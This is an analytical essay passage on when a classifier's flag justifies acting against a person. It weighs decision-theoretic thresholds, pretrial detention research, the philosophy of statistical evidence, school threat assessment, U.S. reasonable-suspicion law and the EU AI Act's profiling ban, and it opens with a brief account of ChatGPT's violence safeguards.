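OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a safeguard that uses short, temporary notes about signs of danger in a user's previous chats. If a user talks about hurting a classmate and in a later chat asks an ordinary-looking question about the school's doors, ChatGPT can use the note to answer more carefully. In tests across several conversations about harming others, the notes improved the rate of safe responses by 52%. In everyday conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between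 answers written with and without the notes. OpenAI did not publish how often the notes led ChatGPT to refuse a harmless request.

In October, OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on seriously hurting someone, and that it may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if it closes the teenager's account over violence. A false alarm at this stage may cause an awkward family conversation, which is much easier to put right than an arrest.

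Blocking can't replace referrals entirely. A person who already has a gun and knows where the school is may not need anything from a chatbot, and a refusal doesn't warn the people in danger. But blocking can deny help to attackers whom no reviewer would have recognized, without giving the police anyone's name.

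## When a flag could justify acting against someone

How often a flag must be right to justify action depends on what an agency or company does to the people it flags. Decision theory gives a formula for this minimum rate.

### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that a flagged person is dangerous. If nobody knows anything about the person except the flag, p is the classifier's precision. Let H be the harm that acting does to an innocent person, and let B be the net benefit of acting against a real attacker, which is the harm prevented minus the harm done to the attacker. On average, acting brings a benefit of pB and a harm of (1 − p)H. The benefit is larger when pB > (1 − p)H, or

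p > H / (H + B)

An agency should act on a flag when p/(1 − p) > H/B, where p is the share of flags that are right, B is the benefit of acting on a right flag, and H is the harm of acting on a wrong one. If B is nine times H, more than one flag in ten must be right. The condition holds when the classifier's likelihood ratio exceeds (H/B) × (1 − π)/π, where π is the base rate.

To use the rule, an agency has to measure very different harms on one scale. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson asked survey respondents to compare being the victim of a crime with spending time in jail. The median respondent thought a day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, gender and class, and among people who had been jailed or victimized.

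The table measures harm in days in jail. All its numbers are invented. Each attacker would kill one person, and a death counts as 30,000 days, or about 82 years.

| Action | Harm to an innocent person (H) | Chance of stopping an attacker | Net benefit against an attacker (B) | How often a flag must be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a counselor | 0.1 | 1% | 299.9 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Police visit | 3 | 5% | 1,497 | 1 in 500 |
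| A year in jail | 360 | 60% | 17,640 | 1 in 50 |
| Killing | 30,000 | 100% | 0 | Always |

In the earlier example of a million people, one flag in 102 was right. On these numbers, such a flag would justify a conversation or a police visit, but not a year in jail. Killing a flagged person would prevent as much harm as it caused only if the flag were certain to be right, because the attacker's death counts as much as the victim's. Someone who gave the attacker's life no weight would set the threshold at 50%.

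Stevenson and Mayson argue that American law requires courts to count the harm to a defendant in full, because it forbids punishment before trial. Their median respondent rated a month in jail as bad as an aggravated assault. By that measure, jailing a defendant for a month to prevent an aggravated assault would prevent as much harm as it causes only if the assault were certain. In a study of COMPAS, only 2.5% of defendants in the highest risk group were rearrested for a violent offense within a month. At that rate, a court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such offense, so the offense would have to be 40 times as bad as a month in jail to justify detaining them. Many violent offenses never lead to an arrest, but even if the true risk were 10%, preventing one offense would require jailing ten people for a month each.

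The conclusion that no existing tool can identify people who warrant detention is convincing for an average violent offense. It is less convincing for a defendant who has threatened to kill a particular witness, but in that case the threat is the main reason for detention and the score adds little.

Passing the threshold doesn't justify an action if a milder one would do better. Suppose 3% of flagged people are attackers. By the table's figures, a year in jail would produce an average net benefit of 180 days per flagged person. Supervision that did 30 days' worth of harm and stopped half of the attackers would produce 420 days. Stevenson and Mayson likewise argue in The Appeal's *Virtually No One Is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail* that detention is justified only if no less restrictive measure can adequately reduce the risk.

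### When the feared attack is enormous

If each attacker would kill 1,000 people, every threshold in the table would fall by a factor of 1,000, and an agency could kill people if one flag in 1,000 were right. It could kill all 10,098 people flagged in the earlier example, 9,999 of them innocent, because the 99 attackers among them would have killed 99,000. For a year in jail, the threshold would be 1 in 50,000. One person in 10,000 in that city is an attacker, so the agency could jail everyone there without running the classifier.

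One objection is that B is speculative. It combines guesses about how many people an attack would kill, how likely the attacker is to go through with it, and how likely the agency is to stop it. If only one in 1,000 supposed attackers would kill 1,000 people and the rest would kill nobody, the average is one death per supposed attacker, and the thresholds return to those in the table. An agency that has never seen such an attack can't check its guesses, and if it can choose B freely, it can justify any threshold.

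Critics also object that small harms add up. The formula does add up the harms to individuals. If police visited all 10,098 flagged people, the visits to innocent people would do about 30,000 days' worth of harm, as much as one death. But the formula leaves out harms that appear only when flags are common. If most of the visits fall on one neighborhood, people there may stop calling the police when they need help. An agency that reruns its classifier every month may also send officers to the same innocent person twelve times a year.

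The deepest objection is that some rights can't be traded for any benefit, so the state may never jail a responsible adult solely to prevent a future crime. Stevenson and Mayson acknowledge that many thoughtful people hold this view, but point out that governments already detain people to prevent harm, for example through civil commitment. The view therefore conflicts with current law, but it could still be right. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, describes the worry that such detention undermines the state's commitment to treating people as responsible agents, who can still decide not to commit the crime.

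People who accept some trading can test whether they apply the rule consistently. Mayson (2018) argues in *Dangerous Defendants* that there is no clear moral or constitutional reason to restrain a defendant more readily than anyone else who is equally dangerous. If so, a government that jails defendants because of a 2.5% risk should also be willing to jail uncharged people with the same risk. Most people would probably reject this, which suggests that they give a defendant's liberty less weight than their own.

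### Statistical and individualized evidence

Even a high probability may be the wrong kind of reason to hold someone responsible. According to *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, philosophers usually trace this puzzle to the gatecrasher example in L. Jonathan Cohen's 1977 book *The Probable and the Provable*. In the version from *Statistical evidence and individual litigants*, organizers sell 100 tickets to a football match but count 1,000 spectators. Each spectator is 90% likely to have sneaked in, but it seems wrong for a court to hold one of them liable on that basis alone. Courts do, however, rely on eyewitnesses, who may be wrong more than 10% of the time.

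Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, explains the difference in terms of causation. In her main example, a cab runs a woman off the road at night, and the woman can't see its color. Six of the ten cabs in town that night belong to Red Cab, so the company is 60% likely to be responsible, which seems to meet the usual standard in a civil suit. But Red Cab's share of the cabs has no causal connection with this accident. A witness who thought the cab looked red would provide individualized evidence, because the cab's being red would explain what the witness saw. Proof that Red Cab had held a drunken party for its drivers that evening would also be individualized evidence, because the party would explain the accident.

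Raising the probability doesn't remove the problem. In another of Thomson's examples, two men independently shoot at a third, one with 95 pellets and the other with five, and a single pellet kills him. The first man is 95% likely to be the killer. Thomson argues that a jury that convicted him of murder because of that probability would be right only by luck. A just verdict requires evidence that, if it is what it seems to be, guarantees his guilt. The worse a wrongful conviction is compared with a wrongful acquittal, the surer the jury must be that it has such evidence. The stakes therefore matter for Thomson, much as H and B do in the decision rule, but probability alone can't satisfy her requirement.

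A man's age and home district are like the share of red cabs, because they would be the same whether or not he was planning an attack. A written plan is individualized evidence, because having the plan would explain why he wrote it. Travel records are harder to classify. A courier's trips seem to count as individualized evidence because being a courier would explain them, but being a reporter would explain the same trips equally well. Some behavioral flags therefore rest on individualized evidence, so critics can't dismiss them all as mere statistics. But an agency can't defend a flag just because it concerns the person's own conduct, since individualized evidence can be very weak, as Thomson stresses.

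In a direct reply, *The Trouble with Statistical Evidence*, Schmalbeck calls her argument unconvincing, though he is "far from sure" that it is wrong. Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistical evidence can be enough for a conviction or a finding of liability. Accuracy is the obvious point in their favor, because a court that rejects statistics that are right 95% of the time and accepts witnesses who are right 80% of the time will punish more innocent people.

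But besides accuracy, it matters whether people can protect themselves by behaving well. The stadium's figures count as much against the 100 people who paid as against those who didn't, so if courts relied on them, buying a ticket wouldn't protect anyone from a lawsuit. Likewise, people can't avoid a flag based on their age or address, however well they behave. Such evidence may be good enough for deciding where to look, but an agency should have more specific evidence before it jails anyone.

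### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to the whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS fits the definition. PredPol doesn't, because it scores places. Travel rules that analysts write by hand don't fit either. SKYNET is borderline, because it looked for people who were already couriers.

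The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight important ones in detail. They looked for seven flaws in each. Four of these flaws also affect the classifiers in earlier sections: proxies that don't match the real target, training data from the wrong population, outcomes that nobody can predict well, and people who game the system.

A good prediction also may not lead to a good decision. If a student is likely to leave school because her family is moving, tutoring won't keep her there. Suppose a program would cut one man's risk of violence from 10% to 9% and another's from 5% to 2%. A classifier would rank the first man higher, but the program would do more good for the second. Acting on a prediction can also make it come true, as when a high bail amount makes a defendant more likely to reoffend.

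Classifiers also can't treat groups equally in every respect when the groups have different base rates. Suppose there are 100 dangerous people in one group of 1,000 and 200 in another, and in both groups a classifier catches half of the dangerous people and half of its flags are right. It will flag 50 of the 900 innocent people in the first group (5.6%) and 100 of the 800 in the second (12.5%). An agency can equalize those rates only by making flags less reliable for one group than for the other or by catching a different share of the dangerous people in each.

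The last flaw is that people have no real chance to challenge a decision. Explaining scores and hearing appeals takes staff time, which cancels some of the savings that made the software attractive. In the Netherlands, a system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused about 30,000 parents, many of whom had no effective way to correct the data, and the scandal brought down the government.

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of all seven flaws in all eight systems. They conclude that people should regard such a system as illegitimate unless its developers show why it is an exception. They would demand less of a travel agency that predicts who wants a vacation than of a court that predicts who will commit a crime, because the stakes are lower and customers can go elsewhere.

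The evidence doesn't quite support a presumption against the whole class. Wang and colleagues chose the eight systems because they were consequential and well documented, and much of the evidence is circumstantial or comes from similar systems. It still makes sense to put the burden of proof on the developer for secret security systems, because only the agency has the data to show how often its flags are right. One of the eight was Facebook's suicide prediction software, which could lead to a welfare check. Wang and colleagues note that its target was whether someone had assessed the user as high-risk, not whether the user attempted suicide.

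### Whether people predict any better

The usual reply is that judges and police officers also make predictions, often bad ones. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared an algorithm with judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial. In a simulation, using the algorithm's ranking could have cut crime by about a quarter without jailing more people, or cut jailing by about 40% without increasing crime. The judges seemed to react to noise as if it were useful information.

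Letting judges correct the algorithm may not help. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Recommendations can also change judges' decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared bail cases with and without recommendations and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases. This is probably because a judge who follows the recommendation gets less of the blame if a released defendant commits a violent crime. A reviewer who clears a flagged person would likewise risk being blamed, so human review may remove fewer false alarms than it should.

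However, not every algorithm predicts better than people do. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool with 137 inputs. A simple formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS.

The reply is strongest for bail, because a judge has to decide about every defendant with or without an algorithm. But an algorithm can be better than a judge without either being good enough to justify detention. An algorithm whose flags are right 10% of the time is better than a judge who is right 5% of the time, but neither is good enough if detention requires being right 50% of the time. Pollanen doubts that the information now available about defendants can support confident decisions to detain individuals to prevent rare violence.

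The comparison hardly applies to mass screening. Before OpenAI built its classifiers, no official was reading the private writing of a billion people to predict who would kill. The alternative may be to forgo mass screening and rely on friends, teachers and relatives to notice that something is wrong.

### Starting from a reported concern

In structured threat assessment, a team investigates a person whom somebody has already reported as worrying, tries to establish whether there is a real plan, and then deals with the underlying problem. The U.S. Secret Service's *What is a behavioral threat assessment in school?* (2025) summarizes research on students who attacked their schools. They fit no single demographic profile, but all had shown concerning behavior beforehand, most had communicated their intent, and half had made observable plans. These figures give the signs' sensitivity but not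 their precision, and most students who worry a teacher never attack anyone.

A common model, developed in Virginia, divides student threats into transient ones, such as a joke or an outburst, and substantive ones, where the student may intend harm. For example, "I'm gonna kill you" can be a joke, an expression of frustration, a challenge to a fight or part of a murder plan (Cornell and Lovegrove, 2012, *Student Threat Assessment as a Method of Reducing Student Suspensions*). A school administrator can settle an obvious joke alone, but calls in mental health staff and a police officer for more serious cases.

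This approach starts from a far higher base rate than mass screening. According to a review by Daviess (2026) in *BTAM*, two large studies found that about 10% of assessed students went on to attempt an attack, and two smaller studies found 2.5% and 17%.

| Team's classification | Attempted an attack, first large study | Attempted an attack, second large study |
|---|---|---|
| Very serious | 29.2% | 30.2% |
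| Serious | 21.5% | 32.6% |
| Transient | 8.0% | 7.0% |

Moving from a 10% risk to one between 21.5% and 32.6% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5 to 4.4, so the teams' judgments are no more informative than the scores of the tools that courts use. The teams' judgments are right more often because somebody had already singled the student out. In a population where one person in 10,000 was an attacker, judgments of the same quality would be right less than once in 2,000 times.

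The risk of a massacre is much lower than the 10% figure. In one of the large studies, 234 cases led to an attempted attack. Other people stopped 57 of the attempts, 102 caused no injuries, and seven caused serious injuries. About three in 1,000 assessments were therefore followed by an attack that caused serious injuries, so a school that bases B on past cases should use a much smaller figure than one that assumes every attack would be a mass shooting.

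The teams also miss dangerous students. In 2013, a Colorado student whom a team had rated a low-level risk killed another student and himself. The team had not used all the available information or followed up enough. Daviess writes that teams correctly identified most of the students who attempted violence as substantive threats, but this is hard to reconcile with the rates in the table. If every case fell into one of the three classes, about 60% to 70% of the attempts would have come from students whose threats the teams had called transient. Her statement could still be right if many cases were in a separate no-threat class. Assessors also disagree about the classes. People who independently classified 148 cases for researchers agreed on 70% of them, according to the University of Virginia's *VA Student Threat Assessment Guidelines Research*.

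The best evidence for the Virginia model comes from a trial in 40 schools. Researchers randomly chose 20 to receive the training first, while the other 20 waited a year. During that year, staff learned of threats made by 201 students.

| What happened to students who made threats | Trained schools | Schools that waited |
|---|---|---|
| Received counseling | 56% | 25% |
| Had a parent conference | 75% | 55% |
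| Received a long suspension | 25% | 49% |
| Had to move to an alternative school | 4% | 20% |

Only seven students carried out their threats, too few to compare the groups, so the trial doesn't show that the model prevents violence. It does show that training can reduce H. A school that responds to a worrying remark with counseling does less harm when it is wrong, so it can justify responding to weaker evidence. The benefit isn't guaranteed, since a 2025 survey of 121 California high schools found that greater use of threat assessment did not reduce suspensions.

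Reports from people can also be biased. In the Florida districts covered by one study, Black students made up about 21% of enrollment but 37% of those referred for assessment, according to the National Criminal Justice Association's *Florida School Threat Assessments Widely Successful, Study Finds*. This could reflect differences in behavior, in what teachers find threatening, or both. The Secret Service is now encouraging police departments to set up similar units for adults, even for cases where nobody has broken the law, Voice of America reported. A police visit may feel much more threatening to an adult than a meeting with a counselor does to a student.

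### Profiles and reasonable suspicion in the United States

American police may briefly stop a person if they can state specific facts that give them a reasonable suspicion of crime. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), the Supreme Court considered whether facts that match a profile can be enough. Andrew Sokolow paid $2,100 for two plane tickets from a roll of $20 bills. He flew from Honolulu to Miami, a known source of drugs, and stayed only 48 hours. He also looked nervous, checked no luggage, and used a name that didn't match the listing for his phone number. Federal agents stopped him on his return and found about a kilogram of cocaine.

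The court upheld the stop by seven votes to two. It accepted that each fact was consistent with innocent travel but found that together they amounted to reasonable suspicion. An agent must state the facts, which still count as evidence if they also appear in a profile. In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall complained that drug courier profiles could be made to fit almost anything. In earlier cases, agents had treated passengers as suspicious for getting off the plane first, last or in the middle.

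As with repeated tests, weak signs add up to strong evidence only if they don't share an innocent cause. A man on his way to a funeral may also buy a ticket at the last minute, stay two days, bring only a small bag and look upset. Courts aren't well placed to notice this. They mostly see the stops that turned up drugs, because innocent travelers who lose ten minutes seldom sue.

The court declined to set a percentage and said only that reasonable suspicion requires considerably less than a 50% chance of wrongdoing. An arrest requires probable cause, which is a higher standard, so American law roughly follows the decision rule by demanding more evidence for more harmful actions. *Sokolow* doesn't settle whether a classifier's flag could justify a stop. An officer who knew only that a computer had produced a high score would have no specific facts to state. If the software listed the behavior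 behind the score, the officer would have facts to state, but a court would still have to ask how many innocent people behave the same way.

### Europe's ban on predicting crime from profiles

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act prohibits using AI to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits. It makes an exception for software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

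The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain how to apply the ban. In one example, quoted by the law firm Wiggin, a police force that predicted crime solely from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status would presumably break the law. According to DLA Piper (2025), the ban can also cover private companies, such as those that work on behalf of the police or assess customers' risk of committing crimes to comply with money laundering rules.

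Because the article covers predictions based "solely" on a profile, it does not prohibit all crime forecasting, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. Police may still be able to use a system that combines a profile with evidence of an actual offense. A chatbot company that reports a user for describing a plan to kill a particular person is probably not relying solely on a profile either, though a report based on a score for the user's general mood and interests would be harder to defend.

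The ban took effect on February 2, 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2, 2025. About a year after the Commission issued its guidelines, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement action. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding. Courts will therefore have to decide how much additional evidence takes a system outside the ban.

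The ban covers any system that relies solely on profiles, however accurate it is. A system that also uses facts about a crime may be allowed even if it is inaccurate. This makes sense if the purpose is to protect people's right to be judged by what they have done, but the ban leaves open how often a permitted system must be right. The EU Court of Justice left a similar gap when it required human review of flagged air passengers without defining what makes a hit correct.

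### Conditions for a justified classifier

Wang and colleagues offer 27 questions for anyone who wants to deploy or challenge a predictive system. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, propose questions about whether a system measures what it should. For systems that flag rare dangerous people, the following conditions would be demanding but possible to test:

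1. **A defined target and action.** The agency states whether it is looking for members of a group, people with a plan or future attackers, over what period, and what it will do to those it flags. Two officials who read the same closed case should agree on whether it was a real one.
2. **A threshold set in advance.** The agency publishes its estimates of H and B before it sees the results, and bases B on past cases instead of the worst attack it can imagine. Its decision should stay the same if B turns out to be a tenth as large.
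3. **Enough correct flags.** Independent investigators follow up a random sample of flagged people from the population the agency really screens, using evidence that the classifier did not have. The lower end of the 95% range for precision must exceed H/(H + B). If 20 people in a sample of 500 are real cases, for example, precision is 4% but could be as low as about 2.5%.
4. **An advantage over simpler methods.** The classifier finds more real cases than random selection, a short written rule or reports from the public would find with the same staff.
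5. **An action that works.** A trial shows that acting on flags prevents harm, and that no milder action does about as well. The READI job program in Chicago shows that researchers can run such trials when the action is an offer of help.
6. **Review that removes errors.** The agency secretly mixes files of people it knows to be harmless into the reviewers' queue, and the reviewers dismiss nearly all of them.
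7. **Specific evidence before force.** Before anyone detains a flagged person, the agency has evidence of a plan or preparation that would be unusual among innocent people in the same situation. The person can see the main points of that evidence and answer them before an independent judge.
8. **Public counts and an end date.** An outside body publishes the number of flags, actions, confirmed cases and known errors, broken down by group. The program ends on a fixed date unless the agency shows that it still meets the other conditions.

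An agency looking for extremely rare attackers may never find enough real cases to meet the third condition. It could still use its classifier for research or to offer voluntary help, as long as the screening itself does little harm. It could not detain someone because of a flag alone. To justify killing someone, the evidence about that person would have to be strong enough without the flag, because nobody could ethically run the trial that the fifth condition requires and no appeal can correct a mistake.
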